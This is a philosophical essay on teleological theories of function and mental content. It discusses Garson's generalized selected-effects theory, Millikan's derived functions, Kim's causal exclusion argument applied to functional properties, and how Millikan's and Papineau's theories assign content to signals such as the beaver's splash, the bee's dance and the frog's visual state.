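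Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, objects to relying on populations at all. Biologists define "population" in several ways, and selection does not seem to need interaction. For example, if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster becomes more common even though neither affects the other. Bourrat would accept that the rocks on the beach have functions, though uninteresting ones. Rocks do not multiply, so selection among them cannot build anything as complicated as an eye. He suggests that functions could come in degrees, depending on how much adaptive change selection has produced.

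Garson replies that functions must not depend on anyone's interests. Whether two wolves interact is a fact about the wolves, but "the wolves of Idaho" form a group only because somebody drew a boundary. This is a good reason to define groups by interaction rather than by lines on a map, but a weaker reason to exclude Bourrat's bacteria, because the difference in how fast they divide doesn't depend on anyone's interests either.

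Schulte's objection led Garson to change the definition. Schulte thinks that the members of a population must compete, in the sense that one harms another's prospects by doing what improves its own. When two hungry mice run for the same food pellet, the faster one gains by what it does to the slower. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and even wears itself away a little. Garson finds this promising but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the others that drink there, but it isn't competing with them. He thinks competition requires something to compete over. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation, since animals can help one another to reach the water. In Garson's revised theory, a population is therefore a collection of individuals of the same type that meet this condition:

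*By using some common resources, they affect one another's ability to use those resources, and in that way affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing.*

This seems to deal with all the rock cases, because colliding rocks don't use up anything the others need. The ball bearing case is less clear. If a bearing in a gap keeps the next one out, the gaps look like a limited resource. Garson could deny that a bearing *uses* a gap, but he would then have to define "use" without assuming that the user has functions.

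The requirement that the individuals be of the same type raises another problem. It is meant to exclude cases such as birds and crabs, which may compete for the same prey without forming one population. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the requirement does not exclude such cases satisfactorily, and that on one reading it is arbitrary. Roloff had already raised a related difficulty about neurons. A neuron's survival depends on that of its octopus, which competes with other octopuses for food, so it is hard to see why the population should be two synapses in one brain and not include the synapses of rival animals. The revised definition does not clearly settle this.

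### Functions inherited from a mechanism

Millikan has a different way to give functions to new things, and it does not require them to form a population. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains it with the chameleon, on the assumption that its skin changes colour for camouflage. (Signalling to other chameleons may be at least part of the real explanation.)

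Selection did not give the colour-changing mechanism the function of producing any particular colour. Its function is relational, namely to produce a pattern that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. When the animal sits on a certain green and brown plant, the mechanism is supposed to produce a green and brown pattern. Perhaps no chameleon ever had exactly that pattern before. It can still have the function of hiding the animal from predators, because the mechanism is supposed to hide the animal by producing it. Millikan calls this a derived function. In general, an item has an effect as a derived function under these conditions:

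- Its producer has the function of making such an item and also the function of bringing about the effect.
- The producer is supposed to bring about the effect by first making the item.
- The producer made the item in roughly the way that such producers did when they performed their function in the past.

The same account can apply to the octopus. Its brain plausibly has an inherited mechanism for strengthening synapses that lead to successful behaviour. If retreating from crabs succeeds, the strengthened synapse has the derived function of causing retreat.

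Garson agrees that derived functions can explain much of this, but he finds the route unnecessarily complicated. He sees no reason to deny synapses functions of their own and then restore those functions through a mechanism. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing extra, because anyone who accepts that selection can favour a mechanism for matching its surroundings already accepts relational functions, and derived functions are only a more specific way of describing them. This seems right, and it makes the charge of needless complication hard to sustain. It does not show that the functions Garson attributes directly to synapses are unreal, and Roloff doesn't claim that it does.

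Garson and Papineau think that addictive drugs show the limits of derived functions. Nicotine causes the brain to release dopamine, a chemical that normally signals an unexpected reward. The dopamine strengthens synapses that lead to more drug-taking, even if the drug brought no real reward. Garson and Papineau hold that leading to the drug is a function of these synapses but not a derived function, because the drug has short-circuited the learning mechanism. Roloff answers that Millikan requires only that a product come about in approximately the normal way. Millikan needs this leeway so that malformed hearts still count as hearts and false beliefs as beliefs. But she does not define how close the approximation must be, so it is hard to tell whether the drug case qualifies.

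The two theories differ more clearly if a learning mechanism arises by accident. On Millikan's theory, the mechanism has no function because it was not selected for, so its products cannot inherit one from it. On Garson's theory, they could still acquire functions by competing with one another.

### Conflicting functions

If several selection processes can create functions, those functions can conflict. Antibodies evolved to attack foreign particles, but the body can also multiply an antibody that attacks healthy tissue. On Garson's theory, attacking healthy tissue could then be that antibody's function. Similarly, the brain's reward system evolved to motivate the pursuit of things like food and sex, but learning could give it the function of motivating the pursuit of cocaine instead.

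Harriet Fagerberg regards this as a reason to reject the generalized theory. She objects that the same effect can count as a function because of what happened in one lifetime and as a malfunction because of evolution. A treatment that stopped the antibody from attacking the patient would then make it fail at one of its functions. Having two functions is not a problem in itself, since a trait may perform one and fail at the other.

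Garson accepts that such conflicts occur and thinks they are a fruitful consequence of the theory. A theory of belief is no worse for allowing people to hold conflicting beliefs. He adds that the traditional theory allows conflicts too, because selection can act at several levels. Among water striders, a kind of insect, aggressive males may do better than other males in their group, while groups with many such males do worse. The example does not quite support his point, because between-group selection against aggression does not give aggression a contrary function, although it might give one to restraint. Still, the traditional theory does not rule out selection favouring a trait for opposite effects at two levels, so conflict alone is not a decisive reason to prefer the traditional theory. But anyone who wants to base content on functions will have to say which function counts when they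 conflict.

### Functions that come from makers

Artefacts can have functions without any history of selection. The first corkscrew was for pulling corks before it had pulled one, because its maker intended it for that. It could also have failed to pull them if the metal had been too soft. It had its shape because its maker wanted that effect, since there were no earlier corkscrews whose effects could explain it.

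Garson offers his theory for biological functions only. Fagerberg points out that artefact functions also differ from accidents, allow for failure and help to explain why a thing is as it is, yet Garson does not bring them under the same theory. She infers that the parity argument shows at most that retention creates functions of some kind, not that they are the same kind as the heart's. Garson can reply that a biological function involves an actual past effect, while an artefact's function involves only an intended one. This difference is real, but relying on it means his case depends on more than the three features with which he began.

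Minds can play a part in selection without making the resulting functions depend on intentions. If females prefer males with long tails, their choices help explain why long tails spread, but the tails' function depends on which males left offspring, not on what anyone intends the tails to do. Training an artificial system is less clear-cut, because people choose the measure of success and an automatic process then keeps the changes that improve the score.

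A function that depends on a maker's intention cannot explain original content, because the intention already has content. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, the alarm is false only because its designers meant the sound to indicate a fire.

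## Are functional properties causes in their own right?

The selected effects theory assumes that hearts spread because they could pump blood. The ability to pump blood is a functional property, which means it is defined by what its bearer can do, and a thing can have it without any history. But a heart is also an arrangement of muscle cells, and ultimately of particles, and physics could presumably account for every beat at that level. If the particles cause everything the heart does, the ability to pump may have caused nothing, not even the spread of hearts.

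### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave this worry its best-known form in arguments about the mind. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, illustrates it with a person who decides to close a window because of the noise outside. Her decision takes place in her brain, so it has physical properties as well as the mental property of being a decision to close the window. The causal exclusion argument concerns what the mental property contributes:

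1. Every physical effect, such as the movement of her arm, has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical world.
2. The mental property is not identical to any physical property.
3. An effect cannot have two complete and independent causes, except in rare cases of overdetermination.
4. Deliberate movements are not all cases of overdetermination.
5. The mental property therefore does not cause the movement.

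Overdetermination occurs when, for example, two marksmen's bullets hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment and either alone would have killed her. Such coincidences are possible, but it is hard to believe that one happens whenever somebody moves on purpose. Kim concluded that a mental property can be a cause only if it reduces to a physical one.

The argument is not specific to minds, and functional properties look especially vulnerable to it. Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, takes functionalism to identify a mental property with the property of having some *other* property that plays a certain causal role. That other property then seems to cause everything the mental property was supposed to cause. Similarly, a chemical in a sleeping pill puts people to sleep, and calling the pill a sleeping pill means only that it contains some such chemical.

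### Selection and downward causation

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "downward causation" in 1974 for the influence of a higher-level system on a lower-level one. One of his examples was the jaw of a worker termite, whose hinges and muscle attachments obey the laws of levers. To explain why the jaw's proteins are where they are, we have to mention that jaws which worked well as levers helped earlier termites. *Where to look for emergent properties* (Vicente 2013) quotes Campbell's claim that the laws of a selective system "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances". Campbell allowed that the science of particles might explain every structure on which selection acts, but denied that it could predict which forms would become most abundant.

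Many later writers use "downward causation" differently, to mean the influence of a whole on its own parts. A hurricane keeps its shape while air passes through it, and some philosophers think the overall pattern constrains how the air moves. Vicente finds such cases inconclusive, because a reductionist can always answer that an explanation in terms of particles exists, even if nobody can work it out. In Campbell's termite example, the jaws of earlier termites affect the proteins of later ones, so the example doesn't depend on a whole acting on its own parts.

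Alexander Bird argued for a related view in his chapter *Causal Exclusion and Evolved Emergent Properties*. An emergent property here depends on physical properties without being identical to any of them, and still has effects in the physical world. Bird's candidates are evolved functional properties. Selection at least suggests where to look for their effects. An evolved organ exists partly because of what earlier organs could do, so those abilities help to explain why a certain physical structure is there.

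Vicente gives the most explicit argument, which has four steps:

1. Selection mechanisms pick things out by what they can do, or by how they compare with their rivals. A clockmaker chooses a cogwheel because it can transmit a certain movement.
2. Explanations that cite these properties carry causal information that no physical explanation carries.
3. The two kinds of explanation do not compete, so we can accept both.
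4. Anyone who accepts a causal explanation is committed to the cause it cites. The properties in question are therefore causes.

Vicente uses "physical" to mean properties that appear in the laws of physics, and being a blood pump is not one of them. He acknowledges that biological properties count as physical on some broader definitions, which would make his conclusion much less surprising.

### The weakest antelope

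Vicente's main example is a lion that hunts a herd of antelopes and kills the weakest. One explanation of the death is that the lion's tooth pierced the antelope's jugular vein and the antelope bled to death. The bite resulted from the speeds and paths of the two animals, which in turn resulted from events in their brains. A physicist could in principle describe all of this. The other explanation is that the antelope was the weakest of its herd.

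Vicente argues that even a detailed physical history of a lion killing an antelope leaves something out. The tooth might have gone in elsewhere, or the chase might have lasted longer, but the antelope would very probably still have died if it was the weakest in its herd. If it had not been the weakest, it would have had a much better chance of surviving. He also imagines a God who knows only the minute physical history of this one death. God might predict that the hungry lion will kill any antelope with the same build, but the lion will usually do so only if the rest of that antelope's herd is stronger.

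To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose we can measure strength on a scale and the lion always catches the weakest animal.

| The antelope's strength | The other antelopes' strengths | Is it the weakest? | Does it die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 4.5 | 5, 6, 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 5.5 | 5, 6, 7 | No | No |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6, 7 | No | No |

Whether the antelope dies depends on its herd as well as its own strength, since an antelope of strength 4 dies in one herd and survives in another. One could list the outcome for every combination of strength and herd, but Vicente thinks we would still want to know what explains the list. The lion may run at the herd and catch whichever animal falls behind, without recognising which is weakest.

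He supports this with James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, X is a cause of Y relative to a set of variables if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. Adding an even weaker animal to the herd saves the antelope without altering it. Making the antelope slightly stronger, but still the weakest, doesn't save it. Its survival depends on how it compares with the others, so being the weakest seems to be a cause of its death.

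### Does extra information show extra causal power?

Information about what would have happened is not always information about causes. Kistler describes a radio station that broadcasts to two places equally far away in opposite directions. If the signal had not reached one of them, it would not have reached the other, but neither arrival causes the other. Woodward's test gives the right result here, because a screen that blocked the signal at one place would make no difference at the other. The antelope's rank passes this test, so Vicente has more than a correlation.

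However, the result depends on which variables are in the set. If it contains only the antelope's own strength and its rank, one can change either without changing the other. If it also contains the strengths of all the other animals, an intervention on rank has to hold every animal's strength fixed. Rank then cannot change, because no two rows of the table have the same strengths but different answers in the third column. Vicente needs a reason for leaving the other strengths out, and Woodward's theory does not obviously supply one.

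This is a general difficulty for the theory. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that without better limits on the variables, the theory either gives us no reason to prefer high-level explanations or leads us to ones so general that they are nearly empty. One of Vicente's comparisons shows how this might happen. A pigeon that pecks at red things pecks at a scarlet circle. "Because it was red" is more informative in one way than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. But "because it was red, or had some other feature that would have made the pigeon peck" covers even more cases but explains almost nothing.

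The third step of Vicente's argument also has a problem, because the hole in the jugular is not the competitor Kim has in mind. The antelope was the weakest before the lion bit it, and that is partly why the lion bit it. An earlier cause does not compete with a later one that it leads to. Nor do causes compete if they work together, as when a car skids off the road because of the rain and its bald tyres (Sober 1999). Kim's competitor would be the whole physical state of lion and herd at the start of the chase. By closure, that state (together with anything else that affects the hunt) is enough for the death, and it also makes this antelope the weakest.

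Vicente replies that a sufficient cause need not be the only cause. He doubts that physics has established closure, but he grants it, and accepts that his view involves an odd kind of overdetermination. He defends this by noting that we feel no tension between the two explanations of the antelope's death, whereas we do when someone explains an action both by a decision and by events in the brain. This is weak evidence, since we may feel no tension only because we tend to compare the antelope's rank with the bite rather than with the state of the herd that gave it that rank.

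The imagined God does not settle the question either. Someone who knew the complete physical state of the herd and the laws of physics could work out what would happen in every row of the table. But the calculation would not provide a short statement of what the fatal rows have in common. That statement describes an objective pattern, and anyone who wanted to protect an antelope would need it. Whether the pattern adds a second cause depends on what causation is. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, reports the common objection that exclusion does not threaten causation if causation is only one thing's depending on another. If a cause must instead transmit something like energy, the antelope's rank is not a cause, because it transmits nothing. Vicente accepts this consequence but thinks such theories work only for causation in physics.

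Kistler's own theory combines the two ideas. One event causes another by transmitting some conserved quantity, such as energy. A property of the first event is *causally responsible* for a property of the second if a law links them, even a law with exceptions. If lions generally kill the weakest of a herd, being the weakest could be causally responsible for the antelope's death, although the energy was transmitted through muscles and teeth. This seems to be the most plausible version of what Vicente wants, because it gives the antelope's relative weakness a real causal role without adding a second process alongside the physical one.

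### Is a heart like the antelope?

The heart is the case that matters for the selected effects theory, because a single death does not give anything a function. Vicente says that hearts are there because they are blood pumps. We could learn from a complete physical history that some structures lasted and others disappeared, but not that the ones that lasted were those that could do something useful.

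In a note, however, he admits that the case is "not nearly as clear" for functional properties such as being a blood pump. Bringing in a weaker rival changes the antelope's rank without changing the antelope, but the only way to stop a heart from being able to pump is to alter its physical make-up, for example by weakening its muscle. One can change the make-up and keep the ability only if the new make-up has the relevant causal powers of the old one, so no experiment can test the ability to pump separately from all of its physical basis.

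The difference between the two cases is smaller than the note suggests, because the antelope's rank is also fixed once the whole herd is. But the difference does affect what Sober's imagined experiments on hearts can establish. They can show that hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping, but they do not separate pumping from the muscle that does it. The first result is enough for the selected effects theory, which has to distinguish a heart's function from its side effects, but Vicente's conclusion about non-physical causes requires something like a separation of pumping from the muscle.

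Suppose a population begins with equal numbers of three heritable variants of the heart. Two have differently arranged muscle but pump equally well, and their bearers leave 1.00 offspring each on average. The third pumps less well, and its bearers leave 0.95. After 50 generations, the first two variants each make up about 48 per cent of the population and the third less than 4 per cent. If the arrangement of the muscle has no other effect on survival, knowing how well each variant pumps is enough to predict this result. The explanation should therefore cite pumping, but this does not show that pumping has causal powers beyond those of the muscle.

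A more modest reply to Kim doesn't require such a power. A heart's physical make-up gives it many causal powers, including powers to move blood, make a noise and press on the lungs. The ability to pump might consist of only the power to move blood. If the ability and the make-up literally share that power, they aren't two independent causes of the blood's movement, so Kim's exclusion argument doesn't apply. Bennett discusses this strategy, which comes from Jessica Wilson's work on emergence, in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, and argues that its advantages come with bigger drawbacks than they appear to. If the strategy works, the ability to pump is a genuine cause but adds nothing to what the muscle can do.

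Kim's argument could also be applied to selection itself. Some philosophers treat selection as a process in whole populations, but every change in a population consists of births and deaths, which have causes of their own. Haug (2007), in *Of Mice and Metaphysics*, answers that these individual-level causes do not pre-empt the population-level process, because they realise it. As with hearts, anyone who defends selection this way has to explain why realising a cause is different from competing with it.

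### Why different structures do the same job

Octopuses and people have very different nervous systems, but both may feel pain. Philosophers call a property multiply realised if things with different physical make-ups can have it. Since the 1960s, Fodor and Hilary Putnam have used multiple realisation to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. This leaves the puzzle of why such different things behave alike. Fodor was baffled that there were any sciences other than physics. "I don't even know how to think about why," he wrote, in a passage that Loewer quotes in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*.

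Kim did not dispute multiple realisation, but he thought it counted against Fodor and Putnam. A scientific kind should be projectible, meaning that finding a property in some members gives us reason to expect it in others. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains the difficulty with a drug trial. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. They all therefore have *arthritis or lupus*, but the trial gives no reason to expect that ibuprofen helps people with lupus. If pain is one physical state in people and an unrelated one in octopuses, then pain looks like *arthritis or lupus*, and we could not project findings about it from one species to the other.

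Selection offers an answer, which both Block and Papineau have defended. Godman (2014) explains it in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* using two laws about pain, that bodily damage causes it and that it leads animals to avoid the source of the damage. It would be a strange coincidence if unrelated physical states in many species just happened to fit both laws. But an animal that avoids what damages it tends to leave more offspring, so selection could preserve a state with these causes and effects in each lineage, whatever the state was made of. From considerations of this kind, Papineau (1993) concludes in *Philosophical Naturalism* that physicalism requires reductionism about everything except the products of selection.

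Rosenberg (2001) argues that selection makes different realisations likely, because it favours anything that solves a problem well enough for its bearer to survive and reproduce. If a problem has two good solutions and variation can reach both, different populations may end up with different ones. Rosenberg adds that evolution often resembles an arms race, in which each move provokes a countermove, so the conditions a structure has to meet change.

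Godman objects that this explains very little similarity. If things in pain share only the role for which selection preserved their states, we can predict that those states will play this role, but little else. She quotes Mark Couch's remark that it is hardly informative to learn that eyes respond to light. Vision scientists want generalisations that tell them something new.

Block accepts part of this. He thinks selection by itself would produce mostly superficial similarities, but the laws of nature limit what it can produce. A real thinker needs more structure than the thinking teacups in Disney films, and an eye needs transparent material at the front, for which few materials are suitable. His best example of a deeper similarity comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people generalise from one stimulus to others. The probability of generalising falls exponentially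 with distance in an abstract space of perceived similarity. If it halves at one unit of distance, it is a quarter at two units and an eighth at three. This holds for pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code, and Block expects it to hold for other evolved perceivers.

Other facts about pain probably do not carry over to creatures whose pains have a different physical basis. During the Second World War, American pilots in unpressurised planes felt pains from old dental work done without local anaesthetic. Selection can hardly have favoured this, so such creatures may not share it. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and relative to the properties one wants to predict. This answers Godman in part, but one law of generalisation doesn't show that such laws are common.

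Even where selection explains a shared pattern, it does not follow that the shared property is a further cause. Block gives the example of pens. Because people design pens for a purpose, one can predict that the next pen will not dissolve in ink, but he sees no reason to think that *being a pen* therefore causes anything. In *Reduction, causation and natural selection*, Rubio Krohne (2025) is more hopeful and suggests that selection could separate the functional properties that are causes from those that are not. If this means that a functional property becomes a cause only after selection, it is hard to see how the property could have helped to start that selection. One could answer that the physical make-up of the first instances started selection, and that the functional property matters only once selection has produced several ways of having it, but this concedes that the functional property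 did not start selection.

### The ability to pump and the function of pumping

Most of these arguments concern what hearts can do. Having the function of pumping is a different property, although English often uses the same word for both. Vicente calls a property functional if it is defined by what a thing does, and *teleofunctional* if it is defined by what the thing ought to do. On the selected effects theory, a heart has teleofunctional properties because of what earlier hearts did.

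An organ can have either the ability to pump blood or the function of pumping it without having the other. The first organ that pumped blood, like the first striped zebra's stripes, had an ability but not yet a function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function, but having it does not make the heart move any blood. Vicente claims that no counterexample has shown Wright's two clauses to be unnecessary for having a function, but the diseased heart seems to be such a counterexample if the clauses are about that particular heart.

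On Millikan's theory, the first instance of a new adaptation has no function, which Koons counts against the theory in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*. But this result fits the causal order, because selection gives rise to the function and so the function could not have caused that selection. Similarly, a soldier becomes a veteran by having served, so being a veteran did not help him to serve.

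Koons prefers a version of Wright's view on which the general fact that hearts tend to pump helps cause hearts to exist. Millikan had objected that Wright never explains how a truth about a present heart could cause that heart to be there. Koons answers that what hearts tend to do is a lasting fact about causes and effects, not a fact about the present heart. Even if he is right, that fact concerns what hearts can do, and it affects which animals survive only when particular hearts actually pump. Koons's own theory makes a thing's function depend on its present organisation and on general causal facts, so it does not need to separate function from ability as sharply as a historical theory does.

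A function can still appear in a true explanation of why hearts exist. On the historical theory, "hearts are there because their function is to pump blood" means that earlier hearts pumped blood and spread for that reason. The causes in this explanation are the earlier hearts' abilities and what those hearts did with them, and the present heart's function is not a further cause. The same distinction between abilities and functions applies to mental states, so even if abilities could be fully defended as causes against Kim, it would remain open whether content, if it depends on function, causes anything.

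## Can a state's content come from how it is used?

A failing heart doesn't misrepresent anything, so a theory that bases content on functions has to explain how a frog's visual state differs from a heart. One answer is that another part of the frog uses the state to guide action, and the action benefits the frog only if the world is a certain way. Perhaps the state represents the world as being that way. Millikan and Papineau both defend versions of this idea, and a more recent version extends it to skills that an animal learns in its own lifetime.

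### A splash and a dive

Millikan's theory, biosemantics, treats every representation as a message from a producer, the system that makes it, to a consumer, the system that acts on it. Selection or learning must have fitted the two to each other, so that each depends on the other to do its own job. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The producer and consumers here are whole animals, but they can also be parts of one animal. In a frog, the visual system produces a state and the system that controls the tongue consumes it.

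Millikan begins with the consumers to find out what a splash means. We may assume that diving after a splash spread among beavers because it got them away from danger, so getting them away from danger is its function. She then asks how earlier consumers performed this function on the occasions that helped diving to spread, and she calls that way "Normal", with a capital letter. A Normal condition is one that must hold for a consumer to succeed in that way, but it need not hold often. Most sperm never come near an egg, but reaching one is still part of how sperm Normally perform their function.

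When an ancestral beaver dived after a splash and escaped, there was danger near the splash at that time. When there was no danger, the beaver only wasted energy. Place and time matter because a splash in another pond, or an hour later, would have been of use only if there was danger there and then. The whole signal therefore consists of the splash together with its place and time, and it follows this rule:

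splash at place *l* and time *t* ↔ danger at place *l* and time *t*.

Millikan calls this a mapping rule. It pairs every signal in a set with a state of affairs, in such a way that a change in the signal matches a change in the state of affairs. Her account of content for belief-like representations then comes to this:

*A representation's content is the state of affairs that a mapping rule pairs with it, where it is a Normal condition for the consumer's performing its function that representations of that set correspond to the world by that rule.*

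If a beaver slaps its tail at a floating log, the splash is false because there is no danger. It would be false even if logs caused most splashes, because dives away from logs did nothing to make diving spread. The crude causal theory would have to count logs as part of what a splash means. On this account, the heart lacks a consumer that acts on heartbeats in a way that depends on their matching conditions elsewhere by a rule.

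### The rule in a bee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees then fly out to look for it. In the main part of the dance, the waggle run, the bee moves in a straight line while waggling her body. The angle of the run from the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and a longer run goes with nectar that is further away. With θ for the angle, *s* for the duration in seconds and *k* for the distance that goes with each second, the rule is

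run at angle θ from the vertical lasting *s* seconds ↔ nectar at angle θ from the sun, *k* × *s* away.

If *k* is rounded to one kilometre per second, a two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of the vertical means that there is nectar two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. A three-second run at the same angle means that there is nectar three kilometres away in the same direction. The derivation is the same as for the beaver. The function of the bees that follow the dance is to reach nectar, and in most cases where their ancestors reached it by following a dance, there was nectar at the location this rule gives.

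Because the rule covers the whole set, a dance can have content even if no bee has performed it before. If no bee has danced at exactly 42.5 degrees, the first such dance still has a derived function, which it gets from the system that produced it, and the rule maps the dance to the place where the nectar should be.

Bees can also find nectar by luck. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, imagines bees that follow a false dance but come across nectar on the way, and bees that a strong wind blows off course to a patch of flowers. She also imagines bees that fly into a trap whose owner is waiting to carry them to a good site. These cases don't affect what the dance means, even if some ancestors once found nectar in the same way, because the content has to come from one explanation that covers most past successes.

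Besides nectar in the right place, a successful flight needs mild weather, clean air and no bee-eaters along the route. Millikan denies that the dance represents any of these other conditions, because bees cannot vary their dances to match them. The producer therefore matters as well as the consumer. Evolution must have given the producer some systematic method of making signals that fit the rule, even if that method works only in good conditions and usually fails. Millikan rejects the common reading of her early work as implying that the consumer alone determines content.

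Christopher Peacocke raised a subtler problem about beliefs. Suppose Joan believes that every star is hot. Some stars may be so far away that nothing about them can ever affect her, so the belief will serve her just as well if only the nearer stars are hot. A theory based on use might then imply that her belief is only about the nearer stars. Millikan answers that the usefulness of one belief doesn't determine its content, because the rule has to cover beliefs of that general kind. Most of our beliefs about *all* of something, such as the belief that all the cookies have been eaten, concern small groups in which every member matters. Joan's brain also couldn't vary its beliefs according to which stars will one day affect her. The answer seems right but incomplete, because it assumes that "all" works in the same way for stars as for cookies. Millikan concedes that we don't yet know much about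 how people develop such concepts.

### Frog food, oxygen and crows

The same method gives a content for the frog's state. The consumer is the prey-catching system, and its function is to provide food. Suppose for simplicity that the states in the set differ only in when and where they occur. When snapping helped ancestral frogs, there was something nourishing in front of them. So the state means that there is frog food here now. It doesn't mean that there is something small, dark and moving, because catching such a thing did no good unless it was nourishing. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has therefore misrepresented it as food, even though its eyes and nerves are working properly.

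This reading has two advantages over a theory based on causes. The state can mean food even if it never guaranteed that food was present, as long as the two occurred together often enough for frogs to benefit. The state is also about the food rather than the light that reaches the frog's eye, because the food is what nourishes the frog.

But a successful snap required more than food. Without oxygen the frog would have suffocated, and without ordinary gravity its tongue would have missed. If every Normal condition belonged to the content, the state would also mean that the air contains enough oxygen. Several interpreters answer for Millikan that the content includes only conditions specific to the state, which the frog does not need, and which do not Normally hold, when the state is absent. Oxygen is present whether or not the frog is looking at a fly, so it is not part of the content. Millikan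 herself seems to prefer the answer she gives about bees and the weather.

A harder version of the objection is that the theory makes the content too specific. If the fly carries a disease, or if a crow is standing nearby, snapping may kill the frog. Neander argued in 1995 that on Millikan's theory the state should then mean something like *food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by*, with further conditions for everything else that could go wrong. Specificity rules out the condition about the crow, since there is usually no crow nearby whether or not the state occurs, but it does not rule out the condition about infection, because healthy food, like food in general, is Normally in front of the frog only when the state occurs.

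Millikan replies that the state could have such a content only if the visual system had the function of producing states that matched it. She argues that this would require something reaching the eye to carry the information that the food was healthy, and nothing does. Whether this reply works depends on what it takes to carry information. Suppose there is food in front of the frog 1 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of the time when the state occurs, and that one food item in fifty is infected. The state raises the probability of food from 1 to 70 per cent. It also raises the probability of healthy food, from just under 1 per cent to almost 69. If raising the probability is enough, the frog's eye does pick up information about healthy food.

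A stricter standard would require a healthy fly to look different to the frog from an infected one. It doesn't, but a pellet also looks just like a fly to a frog, so the same standard would rule out food as the content. Millikan needs a standard that lets the frog's state represent food but not healthy food, and it is not obvious what that standard would be.

### Why do the kimu climb the hill?

Paul Pietroski raised a different objection to the theory in 1992, using a story about creatures called the kimu. The kimu are simple and colour-blind, and predators called the snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that puts its brain into a state, B, whenever it sees something red. Kimu that inherit the mechanism enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the red sunrise. The snorf are bad at climbing. The mutation spreads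 only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf.

Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red. On Millikan's theory it represents something like *no snorf this way*, since climbing towards red things helped only when it led away from the snorf. Yet a present-day kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one if it did. Pietroski adds that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

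The flag is weaker evidence than it seems, because the kimu would walk towards it on either reading. On Millikan's reading, the flag fools them as the pellet fools the frog. She accepts that B represents fewer snorf in a certain direction, and replies that we should not confuse what causes a representation with what it represents. Nobody can see that a plant is nutritious, so being nutritious cannot cause a visual state. If a state could represent only what causes it, she argues, a tortoise could never think *chow this way*.

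Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading because she thinks it makes better sense of what the kimu do. She holds that we attribute beliefs and desires to show why an action was reasonable, and that avoiding the snorf is a better reason to climb a hill every morning than seeing something red. But people climb hills just to see the sunrise, and Pietroski's kimu enjoy the sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one may also doubt that psychologists who study perception attribute contents to make behaviour look reasonable. If they aim to explain how a visual system works, it matters more that the kimu's visual system responds to red.

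Papineau thinks the story gets its force from details that Pietroski adds along the way. At first, the kimu have a mechanism that only keeps them away from predators, and it seems natural enough to say that its states represent safety. When Pietroski then describes the kimu as wanting to see red things, he suggests a visual system that could also help them find apples or avoid blood. A state that guided all those activities would have to match a condition that mattered to all of them, and that condition might well be redness. This seems to be the best reply to Pietroski, and it makes content depend on how many different purposes a state serves.

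### Desires first, then beliefs

Many human beliefs serve an open-ended range of purposes. If Joan believes that there is food in the fridge, she may go and eat it, offer some to a neighbour or put off going to the shops. No single result counts as success for that belief, because it depends on what she wants. Papineau therefore explained desires before beliefs in the theory he developed in the 1980s and 1990s:

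- A desire's content is the effect for which some selection process favoured it. The process may have been natural selection among Joan's ancestors, or learning that rewarded her in the recent past.
- A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it is working with.

Suppose Joan is hungry. Her desire has the function of getting her food, since that is what such desires did when selection favoured them. Together with a belief, it sends her to the fridge. The belief represents that there is food in the fridge, because that is what would guarantee that going there gets her food. It has this content even if she formed it by mistaking a box of batteries for cheese, in which case the belief is false and she stays hungry.

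The trouble is that Joan acts on more than one belief. She also believes that the fridge is in the kitchen, that she is in the hall and that she can walk. Food in the fridge will not help her if the fridge is in the garage. Papineau's solution is to apply the formula to sets of beliefs and then compare the sets. A simplified case with two sets shows how this might go:

| What Joan wants | Beliefs she acts on | What guarantees success |
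|---|---|---|
| To eat | A and B | There is food in the fridge, and the fridge is in the kitchen |
| To read a note | B and C | There is a note on the fridge, and the fridge is in the kitchen |

Belief B occurs in both sets, and the common element of the two conditions is that the fridge is in the kitchen, so that is B's content. This leaves A to be about the food and C about the note. The comparison works only if beliefs combine in enough different ways. If A and B only ever guided actions together, Joan's behaviour would not show which of them was about the food.

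Joan may fail even if all her beliefs are true. The laws of nature may be indeterministic, and her walk to the kitchen requires gravity and oxygen, about which she may have no beliefs. Millikan's account faced a similar problem with background conditions. Papineau cannot simply add these conditions to the content of Joan's belief, and if he drops the word "guarantees", he has to say which conditions for success count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it remains unclear how he should modify the account.

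Papineau's theory of desire also has problems, because people want things that no selection process can have favoured. A standard example is John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Others want sunny weather, which their desire cannot help to bring about, or even want to change the past. Papineau could say that these desires are built out of concepts that already have contents from simpler beliefs and desires. That is plausible for the magnolia tree, but nobody has yet worked it out in enough detail.

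### What the desire for water is for

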